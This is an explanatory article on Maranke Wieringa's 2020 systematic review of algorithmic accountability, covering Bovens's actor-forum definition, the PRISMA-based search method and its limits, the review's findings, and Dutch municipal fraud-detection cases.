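# Maranke Wieringa's "What to account for when accounting for algorithms" (FAT* 2020)

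## The paper and the idea of accountability behind it

*What to account for when accounting for algorithms* (2020) is a systematic literature review by Maranke Wieringa of Utrecht University. It covers algorithmic accountability, which concerns who has to answer for the workings and effects of a computer system, to whom, and about what. In a systematic review, unlike an ordinary survey of research, the author decides in advance how to find and select studies.

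Wieringa is the sole author of the 18-page paper. It was first in the accountability session that opened the research programme of the ACM FAT* conference in Barcelona on 28 January 2020, according to the schedule of ACM FAT* (2020). ACM is the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, and FAT* stood for fairness, accountability and transparency. The series was in its third year and was widening its scope. It had selection committees for law and for the social sciences and humanities as well as computer science, which made room for a paper that applies political theory to software. Two days after the session, Wieringa received a best student paper award in a category covering law, the social sciences and the humanities, according to Utrecht University's *Best student paper award (SSH/LAW/PE/EDU)*. The conference changed its name to FAccT straight afterwards, as ACM FAccT's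 page on its 2019 committees explains.

### A popular term without a definition

Wieringa started from the observation that people often called for algorithmic accountability but seldom said what it was. They had obvious reasons to call for it. Volkswagen had deliberately programmed cars to cheat on emissions tests. Amazon had unintentionally built a recruiting tool that discriminated against women, because the company trained it on past hiring data in which men were heavily over-represented. Wieringa thinks unintended harms are more common, and it is also harder to say who should answer for them.

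Governments had begun to address algorithmic accountability. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation was in force, New York City had set up a task force to evaluate automated decision systems, and the Dutch government had included a section on open algorithms in its plan for open government. Yet Wieringa found no thorough definition of the term, and little contact between those who used it and the scholars of government who had long studied accountability.

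The worry was older than the term. Wieringa traces it back as far as "literate programming", the computer scientist Donald Knuth's proposal that programmers write code as an explanation for human readers. In *Computing and Accountability* (1994), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum addressed it directly, focusing on answerability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out that a narrow focus on legal liability tends to miss this, since a manufacturer can pay compensation without anybody explaining what went wrong. One of Nissenbaum's cases was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine involved in deaths and injuries at six sites.

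In a 1996 essay, Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability. The first is the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a program that it is hard to attribute a failure to any of them. The second is that developers dismiss errors as "bugs" that nobody could have avoided. The third is that people blame the computer as though it were a moral agent. The fourth is that software companies keep ownership of their software while disclaiming liability for it in their licence terms. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, returned to these barriers.

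Nicholas Diakopoulos gave the newer phrase a journalistic sense. In *Algorithmic Accountability* (2015), he examined five cases in which reporters had reverse-engineered an algorithm, working out its behaviour from its inputs and outputs. An earlier report, the Tow Center's *Algorithmic Accountability Reporting*, had recommended the technique because trade secrets, the danger of manipulation and complexity made it hard to rely on disclosure. In *The Algorithms Beat*, Diakopoulos described this work as a new direction for journalism's watchdog role, and acknowledged that politicians, courts, academics and activists might pursue algorithmic accountability in their own ways. While Nissenbaum had asked why nobody answers for a failure, Diakopoulos asked how outsiders can find out what a system does when nobody will tell them. Both wrote about accountability, but neither used the word quite as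 students of government did.

### Bovens's definition, clause by clause

To fix the meaning of accountability, Wieringa borrowed a definition from Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration, also at Utrecht. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) was about the European Union, whose critics complained of "accountability deficits" but had no settled way to establish that one existed. He thought the word had become a dustbin for good intentions and proposed a narrower meaning. He defined accountability as a relationship between two parties, which he called the actor and the forum. The actor has an obligation to the forum to explain its conduct and justify it. The forum can question the actor and judge what it did, and the actor may face consequences.

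Suppose the head of a city's parks department closes the public swimming pool for the summer. The head is the actor and the city council is the forum. Either could be a person or an organisation. Bovens includes agencies among the actors, and a superior, a journalist, a parliament, a court or an audit office among the forums. The forum need not be the actor's employer, since a judge could review the closure without having given the parks department its powers.

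The next element, the obligation, is formal if the council's rules require the head to appear, but Bovens also accepts informal obligations, as with press conferences, and ones that actors impose on themselves, as with a voluntary audit. The head must then explain and justify their conduct, which can be something done or left undone. This means giving the reasons for repairing the pool in July instead of January, since announcing the dates of the closure would only inform the public. The council may care about the conduct's cost, its legality or the procedure behind it.

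The remaining clauses concern what the forum can do. Councillors can ask whether the repair could have waited and who signed the contract, and they can approve or condemn the head's conduct. The head may face consequences, such as a reprimand, a smaller budget, dismissal or praise. Bovens preferred "consequences" to "sanctions" because many ombudsmen obtain redress without any formal power to punish, and because forums sometimes reward the actors they judge. The consequences can also come from outside the forum, as when an audit office exposes waste and leaves it to parliament to put pressure on the minister.

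Scholars have disagreed about this last clause, and some hold that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens insists that consequences must be possible, though they need not follow in any given case, because without that possibility the actor is merely sharing information. He counts bad publicity as a consequence, and even the discomfort of explaining oneself in front of television cameras, so on that reading the clause would exclude few public hearings.

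The definition excludes cases that lack one of its elements. If the parks department puts its repair bills on a website and no particular body examines them, there is transparency but no forum. If the head writes a newspaper column about the closure and is free to ignore every awkward reply, there is no duty to answer. If a residents' panel questions the head in private and nobody will ever act on its opinion, the head faces no consequences. Bovens has similar doubts about real citizens' panels, which often lack the power to judge or to sanction. The investigations that Diakopoulos studied are harder to classify. A journalist can serve as a forum, but reverse engineering yields information that the company never offered, and the company may stay silent.

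Consultation before a decision does not count as accountability for Bovens either, because accountability in his sense looks back at what an actor has done. Bovens admits that the two are hard to separate in practice, since a parliament may oblige ministers to defend their position before they leave for a European meeting. The distinction matters for software because Wieringa later asks for accounts of a system before anyone has built it.

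O'Kelly and Dubnick (2014) objected that the picture of an actor before a forum is too narrow. They added two other settings, the agora and the bazaar, the latter growing out of everyday exchanges between people on the ground. Wieringa keeps to the forum. This choice is practical for a literature review because the parts of Bovens's definition (actor, forum, relationship, account, consequences) serve as headings for sorting a scattered body of work. It is also risky because Bovens devised the definition for officials and agencies that exercise public authority, whereas private firms build many of the systems Wieringa has in mind, and a firm does not automatically have to answer to a council.

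### Virtue and mechanism

Bovens returned to the subject three years later because people were still using the word "accountability" to mean different things. *Two Concepts of Accountability* (Bovens, 2010) distinguishes accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism.

Accountability as a virtue means that an actor is open, fair and willing to respond to others. There is no general agreement on its standards, which vary with role, place and period. In most European parliamentary systems, politicians are expected to be responsive to the media and civil servants to avoid public appearances. Politicians like the word for its pleasant associations. Bovens cites a survey by Melvin Dubnick, who found that about 50 to 70 bills proposed in each two-year term of the US Congress between 2001 and 2006 had "accountability" in the title, though most of them scarcely used the word elsewhere.

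As a mechanism, accountability is an arrangement under which somebody can call on the actor to answer, regardless of how the actor behaves. The head of parks might be candid and conscientious in a city whose council never asks about swimming pools, which would be accountability as a virtue without the mechanism. A devious successor who had to answer councillors' questions every month would be subject to the mechanism but lack the virtue.

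Researchers need different evidence to study accountability as a virtue than to study it as a mechanism. Those who study the virtue ask what makes officials behave well, and they find a deficit where officials behave badly. Those who study mechanisms look for gaps in oversight, and then have to establish whether the oversight does any good. Bovens expects it to keep officials behaving well, but also reports a worry that closely watched administrators get better at satisfying their overseers without getting better at their jobs.

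Wieringa adopts Bovens's distinction between accountability as a virtue and as a mechanism, but describes the mechanism more loosely, as the way people start to behave better once they have to be transparent about their work. Bovens would require more, because transparency alone does not provide a forum. The difference matters little, since Wieringa then adopts the 2007 definition in full and treats algorithmic accountability as the same relationship, with an algorithmic system as the thing to explain. Wieringa classes the ACM's code of ethics, which tells software engineers to avoid harm and respect privacy, as an appeal to virtue, and an engineer could endorse all of it without being answerable to anyone.

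### Why the algorithm is more than its code

Wieringa begins with a technical definition of an algorithm as a set of instructions that a computer follows to solve a problem. Reading the instructions would answer only some of the questions a forum might ask, so Wieringa applies accountability to the whole algorithmic system, meaning the software together with the people, organisations, rules and habits that shape its design and use. This view is usually called "socio-technical". Drawing on the anthropologist Nick Seaver, Wieringa adds that such a system looks different from a legal, a technical or a cultural standpoint, and thinks this variety helps accountability.

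An example from Rotterdam in the paper's appendix shows why. The city uses a simple rule-based program to check whether residents who owe it money keep to their repayment arrangements. A payment that differs from the agreed instalment by one cent automatically ends the arrangement. The rule is easy to understand, and Wieringa considers it lawful, though perhaps not compassionate. But the code does not record why the rule is so strict or who chose it. After the 2018 municipal election, a coalition that included left-leaning parties replaced a centre-right one. Civil servants can make small adjustments to their work when the political climate changes, but a program keeps enforcing the old policy until somebody changes it. Wieringa does not report whether the new coalition reviewed the rule, so the case illustrates this danger but does not prove it.

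Another Dutch municipality, which Wieringa does not name, was training a program to remove personal details from permits so that it could publish them. Staff still corrected the output, but the municipality was considering letting the program run unsupervised once it reached 95 per cent accuracy. Wieringa takes this to mean that the program would leave personal data visible in 2.5 per cent of cases and delete too much in another 2.5 per cent, which assumes that the two errors are equally common. Inspecting the program would not show why 95 per cent was good enough, because people in the organisation chose that figure and only they can justify it.

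Wieringa claims three contributions for the paper and describes its results as preliminary. First, the paper brings accountability theory into a debate that had mostly lacked it. Second, it surveys research from many disciplines and sectors, starting from a selection of 242 articles, and arranges the findings by Bovens's clauses, with particular attention to where accountability is likely to fail. Third, it proposes a definition of algorithmic accountability under which several actors may owe accounts to several forums over the life of a system.

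## How the literature was selected and read

The survey and the definition both depend on which articles Wieringa found and how Wieringa read them. The procedure follows PRISMA (Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses), a standard from medicine for reporting systematic reviews. A meta-analysis statistically combines results from several studies. A group of 29 reviewers, methodologists, clinicians, editors and consumers drew up PRISMA because published reviews often left out information that readers needed.

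Authors who follow PRISMA work through a checklist of 27 items. They name the databases they searched and the date, print at least one search query in full, explain how they chose among the results, and report how many studies remained at each stage, ideally in a flow diagram. Liberati, Altman and colleagues (2009), in *The PRISMA Statement for Reporting Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses*, call this "good book keeping", because a reader should be able to work backwards from the included studies to the original search results. The standard mainly covers how authors report a review rather than how they conduct it, so a badly designed search can still comply.

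### Searching for a theme

Much of the checklist concerns trials of medical treatments and has no obvious equivalent in a literature that ranges from philosophy to computer science. In *Doing a systematic review/meta analysis on fuzzy phenomena*, a blog post written while the review was under way, Wieringa (2019) accepts that some items do not apply. Wieringa wanted to keep the step-by-step procedure that others could repeat.

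Wieringa addresses the methodologist Martyn Denscombe's five conditions for a systematic review. The topic should be narrow and clearly defined, there should be a substantial body of findings, the studies should use similar methods, their evidence should be comparable, and the findings are usually quantitative. Algorithmic accountability seems to fail most of these, but Wieringa replies that only the term is vague and young, not the theme. Searching only for "algorithmic accountability" would miss articles on the same problem under headings such as ethics or transparency, just as searching only for "World War I" would miss what people wrote when they called it the Great War.

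Wieringa regards the mixture of methods as an advantage, since a point that recurs across disciplines has survived several kinds of scrutiny. This is less convincing than the argument about terms, because agreement across disciplines is stronger evidence if scholars reached it independently, and those who read and cite one another may not have.

### Building the query

To find out which words other disciplines used, Wieringa began with 27 relevant articles already to hand and collected their keywords, which authors choose to convey an article's content briefly in terms their own field will recognise. Wieringa merged variants and shortened many words with an asterisk, which stands for any ending, so that "govern*" finds both "government" and "governance". This left 79 keywords. Wieringa then recorded which keywords appeared on the same article and mapped the resulting 879 links with Gephi,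 a program for drawing networks.

An example shows how such links become search terms. Wieringa imagines an article with the keywords "big data", "algorithms" and "accountability", which yields three pairs: big data with algorithm*, big data with accountab*, and algorithm* with accountab*. A second article might have the keywords "algorithmic accountability" and "transparency". Wieringa's method splits the first phrase in two, giving three more pairs: algorithm* with accountab*, algorithm* with transparency, and accountab* with transparency. Across the two articles, algorithm* and accountab* occur together twice and every other pair once, so a cut-off of two would keep only that pair. It becomes the search clause "algorithm* AND accountab*", which finds any article with both words in its title, abstract or keywords, even if they never appear side by side.

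In the actual review, Wieringa kept the nine keywords with at least 35 links, and then the pairs among them with a combined weight above four. Wieringa also restored some general terms, such as "big data", to make other clauses more specific. Other researchers have since used similar networks for the same purpose. Grames (2022) presented a method that combines them with text mining, because review teams can unintentionally exclude articles by omitting synonyms from their search terms.

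Wieringa calls the design "recursive" because the steps then repeat. The first query returned 5,145 English titles from Scopus and 2,076 from Web of Science, two large databases of academic publications. Wieringa screened the Web of Science titles by hand and judged 114 articles relevant and another 99 possibly relevant. The 89 relevant articles that had keywords gave a second map of 270 keywords and 2,870 links. Wieringa raised the cut-off to more than ten and used this map to produce the final query. Repeating the steps was meant to cancel out any bias in the choice of the first 27 articles.

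The final query changed the search less than its length suggests. Of its 17 clauses, 11 are redundant. For instance, any article that matches "algorithm* AND data AND ethic*" already matches "algorithm* AND ethic*". The other six search for algorithms together with ethics, governance, accountability or transparency, for algorithms together with both automation and decisions, and for ethics together with "artificial intelligence". The first query had already paired algorithms with ethics, governance and transparency.

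Wieringa made one correction that mattered, changing "accountabl*" in the first query, which matches "accountable" but misses "accountability", to "accountab*" in the final version, which matches both. Otherwise, the core vocabulary came from the original 27 articles and changed little in the second round. This may be because those articles were representative, but a query also tends to find articles that use the words in it.

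### From 21,806 titles to 61 articles

Wieringa ran the final query on 8 November 2018, looking for English publications from 2008 onwards. The starting date reflects a view that computer systems become obsolete quickly.

| Stage | Number of articles |
|---|---|
| English titles from Web of Science | 5,618 |
| English titles from Scopus, without duplicates | 16,188 |
| Left after screening and merging the two lists | 371 |
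| Final selection | 242 |
| Core articles | 93 |
| Articles analysed | 61 |

For each title, Wieringa asked whether algorithmic accountability was the article's main topic. If this was unclear from the title, Wieringa read the abstract, and if doubt remained, the article was provisionally kept. Most results were easy to reject because the searches used common words like "transparency" and returned a lot of unrelated work, such as an article introducing a system for choosing the speed of ships.

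After merging the two lists, Wieringa dropped 34 of the doubtful cases and then kept only articles from journals and conference proceedings. That restriction must have removed another 95, since 242 remained. Wieringa also checked the sources of those 242 against Beall's list of predatory journals, which charge authors to publish without proper review, and found no matches.

Wieringa then used affinity mapping, which groups items by how closely they seem to belong together. Wieringa calls the mapping "rudimentary" and based it on titles and abstracts alone. It yielded the 93 core articles, which seemed closest to the topic.

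Wieringa then excluded about a third of those. She could not obtain five, even after writing to their authors. Seven turned out to be off topic when read in full, 15 were opinion pieces, introductions or other texts that were not original research, three contained no results, and two were excluded for other reasons. These add up to 32, which leaves the 61 articles that Wieringa reports analysing. The appendix, however, gives the total number of exclusions as 30, which would leave 63. PRISMA's record-keeping is meant to let readers catch such discrepancies. The 30 is probably a slip, and it doesn't affect the findings.

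The abstract is more misleading, because there Wieringa mentions 242 collected articles and 93 core articles "presented in this contribution", while the figure of 61 appears only in the appendix. A hurried reader can easily mistake the largest number for the size of the analysis. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of algorithm audits, describes Wieringa's paper as a synthesis of "over 200 English articles". The analysis covers 61, about a quarter of the 242. Another 149 got no further than the sorting of titles and abstracts, which is one good reason to call the results preliminary, as Wieringa does.

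### Reading the articles through Bovens

Wieringa analysed the 61 articles by theme, using the five parts of Bovens's definition as headings. An article about who should inspect a system would contribute to the heading on forums, whatever its author's field and whether or not the author knew of Bovens.

In the blog post, Wieringa calls this approach "diffractive reading", a phrase from the theorist Karen Barad. In physics, diffraction concerns the patterns that waves make when they spread and overlap. Diffractive reading means reading one body of work through another to see what emerges, while respecting the differences between them. Wieringa describes the attitude as "yes, and" rather than "no, because". Wieringa read research on algorithms alongside governance scholars' writing on accountability to see what was new about algorithmic accountability and which parts of it were underdeveloped.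 In the conference paper, Wieringa does not use the phrase and writes only of a thematic analysis.

The approach suits a literature whose authors rarely use the same terms. But a reader who looks for what unites texts will find a good deal of unity, and may miss places where two authors flatly contradict each other. Because the headings were fixed in advance, the reader may also miss arguments that fit none of Bovens's five points. Wieringa does say that mapping the disagreements between disciplines would be a promising next step.

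### How well the method holds up

Wieringa tested the search by checking how many of the 27 articles it started from it had found, which was 20. Four more were not yet in the databases on the day of the search but appeared in a later search, so Wieringa counts 24 of the 27 as findable. The query missed the other three even though they were in the databases. Wieringa suggests their keywords may have been poorly chosen or uncommon.

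This test is biased in the query's favor, because the query's terms came from the same 27 articles. A list of relevant articles compiled by someone else would have been a harder test. The result is better evidence for Wieringa's other, more modest conclusion that Web of Science and Scopus were sensible places to look.

Wieringa judges the method's reliability too severely. Hand screening eliminated between 96 and 98 per cent of the search results, and Wieringa concludes that the method is not very reliable in the traditional sense, although so much noise is to be expected with a fuzzy topic. But a high rejection rate mainly makes screening take longer. Liberati and colleagues treat it as usual for a thorough search to return many records, few of which end up in the review.

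More seriously, readers cannot tell from the paper whether another person would have kept the same 2 to 4 per cent. Wieringa, the sole author, reports no second person to screen or code the articles, and no codebook listing the themes and the rules for applying them. Liberati and colleagues had advised authors to report how many people carried out each stage. They noted that using at least two may reduce the risk of rejecting relevant studies, especially where selection calls for difficult judgements. Deciding from a title whether an article is mainly about algorithmic accountability is surely a difficult judgement, since its author may never use the phrase.

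Page, McKenzie and colleagues (2021) made this point more explicit in *The PRISMA 2020 statement*, which replaced the 2009 version after Wieringa's paper came out. They tell authors to state how many reviewers screened each record and whether they worked independently. They also warn against using the checklist to grade the quality of a review. Wieringa doesn't mention second screeners, so the consistency of the selection is unknown, but this doesn't show that it was poor.

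Wieringa addresses concerns about personal judgement by giving both queries and the cut-offs in the blog post and the appendix. Splitting "algorithmic accountability" into two search words seems harmless, whereas splitting "ethics of care" would destroy its meaning, and Wieringa admits that another researcher might have drawn the line elsewhere. Wieringa argues that anybody who writes about accountability ought to account for their own methods. This disclosure is a fair defence of the query, because critics can rerun it and identify faults such as the redundant clauses. It is a weaker defence of the screening and coding, because the decisions themselves are not shown.

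Relying on keywords disadvantaged some disciplines. Of the 114 articles in the second round, 25 had no keywords and so could not influence the final query, and Wieringa noticed that legal articles lacked them more often than others. Wieringa considers this acceptable because the query could still find legal work through titles and abstracts. But a legal article that uses different vocabulary, such as one on due process in computerised benefit decisions, might contain none of the query's combinations of terms.

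J. J. Gieseking's paper on mapping software shows the difficulty. It shared no keywords with the other papers in the second map, so Wieringa left it out when designing the final query, yet she cites it several times in the findings. Useful work can evidently be written in unusual terms, but the method doesn't use those terms to find more of it.

Wieringa acknowledges that the same mechanism could work against researchers in the Global South. If the first articles come mostly from the debate in richer countries, the query will mostly use that debate's vocabulary, and the search will miss people who discuss the same harms in different words. Wieringa points out that the selection includes several papers with perspectives from the Global South, and promises to discuss the problem in a separate evaluation of the method. Those papers are some reassurance, but we can't tell from them how many others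 the search missed.

Wieringa limited the review to English to make it easier to replicate. The language filter removed only 113 results from Web of Science and 859 from Scopus, but the review may have missed much more research in other languages because the search terms were mostly English words. Such research could generally come up only if it had an English title, abstract or keywords.

The limits on date and type of publication also excluded relevant work, including Nissenbaum's essays from the 1990s and every book and policy report. Wieringa still cites some reports outside the systematic selection. Programs from 2005 may well be obsolete, but arguments about who should answer for them stay relevant longer.

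Finally, Wieringa does not rate the quality of the 61 articles. Under PRISMA, authors assess the risk of bias in each study or explain why they have not. This matters a great deal in medicine, where a flawed trial can distort the estimate of whether a drug works. Wieringa was collecting arguments rather than making such an estimate. Still, the survey can give a passing suggestion the same standing as a well-supported argument, so a claim's inclusion is little indication of how good the evidence for it was.

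## What the review found and how it defined algorithmic accountability

Wieringa sorts the findings under five headings, which is a new grouping, since Bovens's definition has seven elements. Most of the categories within each heading come from Bovens and other scholars of government, while writers on algorithms supply most of the problems and disagreements.

### Actors

Bovens describes four ways for a forum to choose whom to question when, for example, an agency's program wrongly stops somebody's benefits. It can question individual officials about their own part (individual accountability), the head of the agency about everyone below (hierarchical), or the agency itself as a legal body (corporate). It can also hold any member of staff to account for the whole agency (collective). Bovens thinks collective accountability suits only special cases, such as a small cabinet, because it ignores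 who did what.

Wieringa adds three roles to these levels. Decision makers determine what a system should do, developers build it, and users work with it. The legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argue that senior officials cannot remain ignorant of an algorithm's critical details, because they answer to more people than their juniors. Those details include value judgements that somebody has to turn into numbers.

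Writers disagree about how much developers should answer for. Kraemer, van Overveld and Peterson hold developers morally responsible because they cannot avoid making ethical judgements, and say developers should leave choices to the user where possible. Martin (2018), in *Ethical Implications and Accountability of Algorithms*, concludes that designers should answer for an algorithm's ethical implications if their design prevents individuals from taking responsibility for a decision. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe an "accountability gap" between what designers control and what an algorithm does, which is a particular problem with complex systems that learn from data. The gap is a good reason not to blame a programmer for every unexpected output, but a weaker excuse for using an unpredictable system, since somebody made that decision and can explain it.

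How much users can answer for depends on how much control a system gives them. Wieringa borrows a classification from debates about AI weapons. With a human "in the loop", the system makes suggestions that a person must approve. With a human "on the loop", it acts unless a person stops it, and with humans "out of the loop", nobody oversees it. For example, a benefits officer who approved a suggestion can be asked to explain it, but there may be no such officer if the decision was fully automatic.

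Outside suppliers further complicate accountability, because the organisation that uses a system often did not build it. Martin argues that a supplier willingly joins the community in which its system helps to make decisions, and so takes on a moral duty to respect that community's norms. But Martin's argument gives the customer no way to enforce that duty. Wieringa points out that commercial interests may prevent a supplier from disclosing or justifying its choices.

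### Forums and their purposes

Kemper and Kolkman argue that algorithmic accountability needs a "critical audience" that understands the subject well enough to challenge the actor, because an account is of little use to people who cannot follow it. Bovens lists five kinds of forum (political, legal, administrative, professional and social), which ask for different information and apply different criteria. An organisation that faces several of them has what he calls the problem of many eyes.

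Political accountability follows the chain by which voters delegate power to parliament, parliament to ministers, and ministers to civil servants. Civil servants now delegate power to software. In 2002, Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described how this reduces officials' discretion. "Street-level" officials have considerable freedom in how they handle a case, "screen-level" officials have much less, and at "system level" the software replaces the official.

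Courts can apply existing law to algorithms, but the law does not set one acceptable error rate, and lawyers and judges may lack the expertise to examine a complicated system. Broeders and colleagues add that the law regulates data collection quite well but does too little to regulate how data is analyzed and used. Courts and legislation also help other forums, such as through freedom of information requests, although Katherine Fink found that exemptions often limit what these requests reveal.

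Administrative forums include auditors, inspectors and regulators. Many authors consider the existing forums inadequate and call for new ones, and Wieringa cites six works as examples. But the literature contains little on how to design new forums, which leaves open what powers they would have, which systems they would examine and who would pay for them.

Bovens uses the term "professional forums" for bodies like the disciplinary tribunals that judge doctors. Wieringa uses it more loosely, to include colleagues within an organisation and developers whose systems depend on one another. This broader use suits software, but these colleagues and developers lack a tribunal's power to discipline. Social forums consist of citizens, interest groups and other civil society organisations. Wieringa includes in this category Iyad Rahwan's proposal for "society-in-the-loop", in which stakeholders negotiate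 the values that a system should follow. Bovens would probably call this participation rather than accountability, unless the stakeholders could later question and judge whoever ran the system.

Wieringa's discussion of the relationship between actor and forum cites only accountability scholars, and no writing about algorithms. Brandsma and Schillemans (2013), in *The Accountability Cube*, measure three things separately: how much information the actor gives, how intensively the forum discusses it, and what consequences the forum can impose. A long report, for example, may lead to very little discussion. They demonstrated the cube on Dutch and Danish civil servants' input into European decision-making.

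The cube does not specify the purpose of accountability, so Wieringa turns to Bovens, Schillemans and 't Hart (2008), who distinguish three perspectives in *Does Public Accountability Work?*. From a democratic perspective, accountability should let citizens' representatives control the government. From a constitutional perspective, it should prevent or uncover abuses of power, and from a learning perspective, it should make government more effective. The same arrangement can succeed by one of these standards and fail by another. For example, a court that stops an unlawful benefits program has prevented an abuse, but the agency may learn little about how to build a better program.

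### When an account is due

Some writers want an account *ex ante*, before development, through impact assessments or simulations. Others object that nobody can foresee how people will use a system. Vedder and Naudts observe that big data research tends to look for new uses for the same data, while Daniel Neyland warns that an advance account may make one possible future seem more certain than it is. A third group wants accounts throughout a system's life. Neyland took part in designing an "ethical" surveillance system, during which the project team and an ethics board exchanged questions, some of which carried over into later projects.

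Wieringa sides with this third group. The dispute is milder than it looks, because Wieringa cites Vedder and Naudts both for advance impact assessments and for the view that only later accounts are meaningful, and cites Neyland both as a critic of advance accounts and as a supporter of continuous ones. One can consistently hold that an early account is useful but not enough.

Continuous accounts are hard to reconcile with Bovens's description of accountability as "in nature retrospective", and Wieringa does not address the conflict. Much of it can be resolved, because planning consists of decisions, and a forum can ask about the decision to commission a system as soon as somebody has made it. Forecasts of the system's effects still conflict with Bovens's description, because nobody has yet done the things that would cause those effects.

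Wieringa ties the questions a forum might ask to the usual stages of software development. During planning and analysis, the questions cover who, what, where, when and why, as well as whom the system will affect. For example, a forum might ask whose values the system reflects, what alternatives the organisation rejected, and when somebody will review or retire the system.

Questions asked *in medias res*, while the system is being designed, built and tested, concern how it works. They include whether old data are a fair guide to new decisions, what the tests showed, and what the developers changed as a result. Developers may also have to show that a system that ignores ethnicity does not use a proxy for it, such as a postcode. *Ex post*, once the system is in use, a forum can ask whether the system still meets its specification and what the organisation can explain to the people affected.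 The stages overlap, since a failed test may send developers back to planning. Wieringa means the questions as a set to choose from, so not all of them need to be answered.

### Transparency without justification

Computer scientists have worked hard to make algorithms understandable. Guidotti and colleagues distinguish four approaches: explaining a model's overall logic, explaining a single outcome, inspecting a "black box" whose workings are hidden, and building a transparent model. A benefits agency that could show exactly why its program had flagged a claimant would still not have explained why it wanted the program, who chose its aims, or why anyone judged it good enough to use. For Wieringa, transparency is passive and lets people look for themselves, whereas accountability requires somebody to come forward and explain "how it works, and why".

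Transparency can therefore lack both a justification and the forum that Bovens requires. Bovens still considers open government a prerequisite for accountability. Technical explanations can be equally useful, because a claimant who knows the reason for a decision is better able to contest it. Johnson, an ethicist at the University of Virginia, also thinks the debate about algorithms has focused too narrowly on their opacity, and treats accountability as a social practice.

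Disclosing more can make a system harder to understand if it buries the important facts among trivial ones. Wieringa suggests identifying the moments when people made the crucial choices. A forum would then have less to read and could direct its questions to the people who can answer them.

### Consequences and the dispute over self-regulation

A forum's power over the actor determines how it can respond to a bad account. Bovens calls accountability vertical when the forum has formal power, as a court does, and horizontal when the actor answers mainly out of a sense of moral obligation. Diagonal accountability falls between the two, as when an audit office relies on parliament to act on its findings.

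Self-regulation by companies is a horizontal arrangement, and writers disagree about its value. Citron and Pasquale object that it leaves an organisation's first obligation to efficiency rather than public values. Saurwein, Just and Latzer note that it may serve to protect a company's reputation. Wieringa sees a risk of "virtue-washing", a display of good behaviour for ulterior motives, in initiatives like the Partnership on AI, which Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and IBM founded in 2016. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger warned that industry could also take over government policy and make it ineffective.

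Doneda and Almeida are more hopeful about self-regulation, provided that companies and their industry set up bodies to protect public values. Neither side relies on promises alone, but they disagree about whether an industry can create an overseer independent enough to act against its own members. Wieringa cites no comparison of self-regulated and supervised companies that would help settle this.

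Wieringa then lists the points at which accountability is likely to fail:

| Heading | Risks |
|---|---|
| Actor | Many hands; miscommunication between disciplines; unfamiliarity with the domain |
| Forum | Many eyes; delegation to systems; dependencies and power relations between roles; difficulty of informing legal proceedings about black-box systems; too few oversight bodies; miscommunication between disciplines; virtue-washing |
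| Relationship | Undefined perspectives; blurred perspectives; deficits and overloads |
| Account | Stages that are hard to separate; uncertainty about which actor accounts for what; incompleteness |
| Consequences | Virtue-washing; few means of enforcement |

The list is better for suggesting risks to look for than for diagnosing problems, because Wieringa neither ranks the risks nor reports how many articles mention each. Some risks, such as the problem of many hands, are general, and researchers can borrow solutions from other fields. Others are specific to algorithms, but Wieringa does not identify them.

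### The definition

Wieringa defines algorithmic accountability as a "networked account" of a socio-technical system that follows the stages of the system's life. Several actors, such as decision makers, developers and users, must explain and justify their decisions, designs or use of the system, and the effects of what they did. Various forums, inside or outside the organisation, may demand an account of particular parts of the system (a modular account) or of the whole (an integral account). Following Bovens, the definition says that forums must be able to ask questions and pass judgement, and that actors may face consequences. The relationship between actors and forums starts from a particular perspective on what accountability is for.

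Bovens had already described organisations in which many people answer to many forums, so the network that Wieringa contrasts with the traditional single forum is less original than other parts of the definition. The more original parts are the life cycle, the distinction between modular and integral accounts, and the inclusion of a perspective, which replaces "relationship" among the five elements. Bovens deliberately separated whether an arrangement counts as accountability from whether it is any good, and used the perspectives only to judge the second. Under Wieringa's definition, it is less clear whether an arrangement with no settled purpose is poor accountability or no accountability at all.

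Modular accounts are practical because examining every algorithm rigorously would take too many resources. A forum could begin with the algorithms that substantially affect individuals and ask only the questions that matter in each case. But if each actor explains only one part, nobody may explain how the parts combine. An integral account would solve this, but the definition does not specify who must provide it.

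Each element can also be too weak or excessive, which Wieringa calls a "Goldilocks-effect". If the actor is vague, there is nobody to question, and if the account is too detailed, the forum may not be able to use it. The idea draws on the accountability deficits and overloads that Bovens and colleagues describe. They consider an overload likely when accountability takes an extraordinary amount of officials' time, applies contradictory criteria, sets standards far beyond good practice, or encourages officials to pursue the standard instead of the goal. The warning is sensible, but Wieringa gives no thresholds, so nobody could use it to measure whether an arrangement is excessive. It is also hard to see how a perspective could be too clearly defined.

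### Three Dutch cases

The paper's appendix describes a municipality of about 100,000 people in the east of the Netherlands that was working with a company on a pilot to detect welfare fraud. Staff could not see how the supplier weighted different factors, so they could not take full accountability for the system. They treated its results like anonymous tips and planned to request access to the algorithm. An investigator told Wieringa that they knew the system worked but had no idea why.

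The municipality is the actor for deciding to run the pilot and for using its results, while the supplier is the actor for the weightings. The municipality is also a forum, because it can question the supplier. It planned to consult the supplier's other customers, who might serve as a forum of peers, but Wieringa mentions no council, court or auditor examining the pilot. The perspective is closest to learning, since the municipality set up the pilot to explore the technology. A benefit claimant would probably care more about protection from abuse.

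The municipality could give a modular account of how it handled the tips, but not an integral one, because it lacked the weightings. It also needed to justify its belief that the system worked, for instance by showing how often the system flagged innocent people. Treating a result as a tip limits its influence, but a tip can still start an investigation. The municipality could presumably end the pilot, but Wieringa reports no way for it to compel the supplier to answer. The definition helps show that the municipality could not fully answer to anyone else because the supplier had not given it enough information.

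In a later, similar case with a clearer outcome, the municipality of Nissewaard, near Rotterdam, used a fraud-detection algorithm from the company Totta Data Lab. TNO, a Dutch research organisation, had difficulty checking whether the company met requirements such as transparency, and found that the program gave different results for the same input. Nissewaard then stopped using it, according to a government answer in the records of the Dutch lower house (Tweede Kamer, 2021). Wieringa cites Totta as an example of a supplier in this field but does not name the company behind the pilot.

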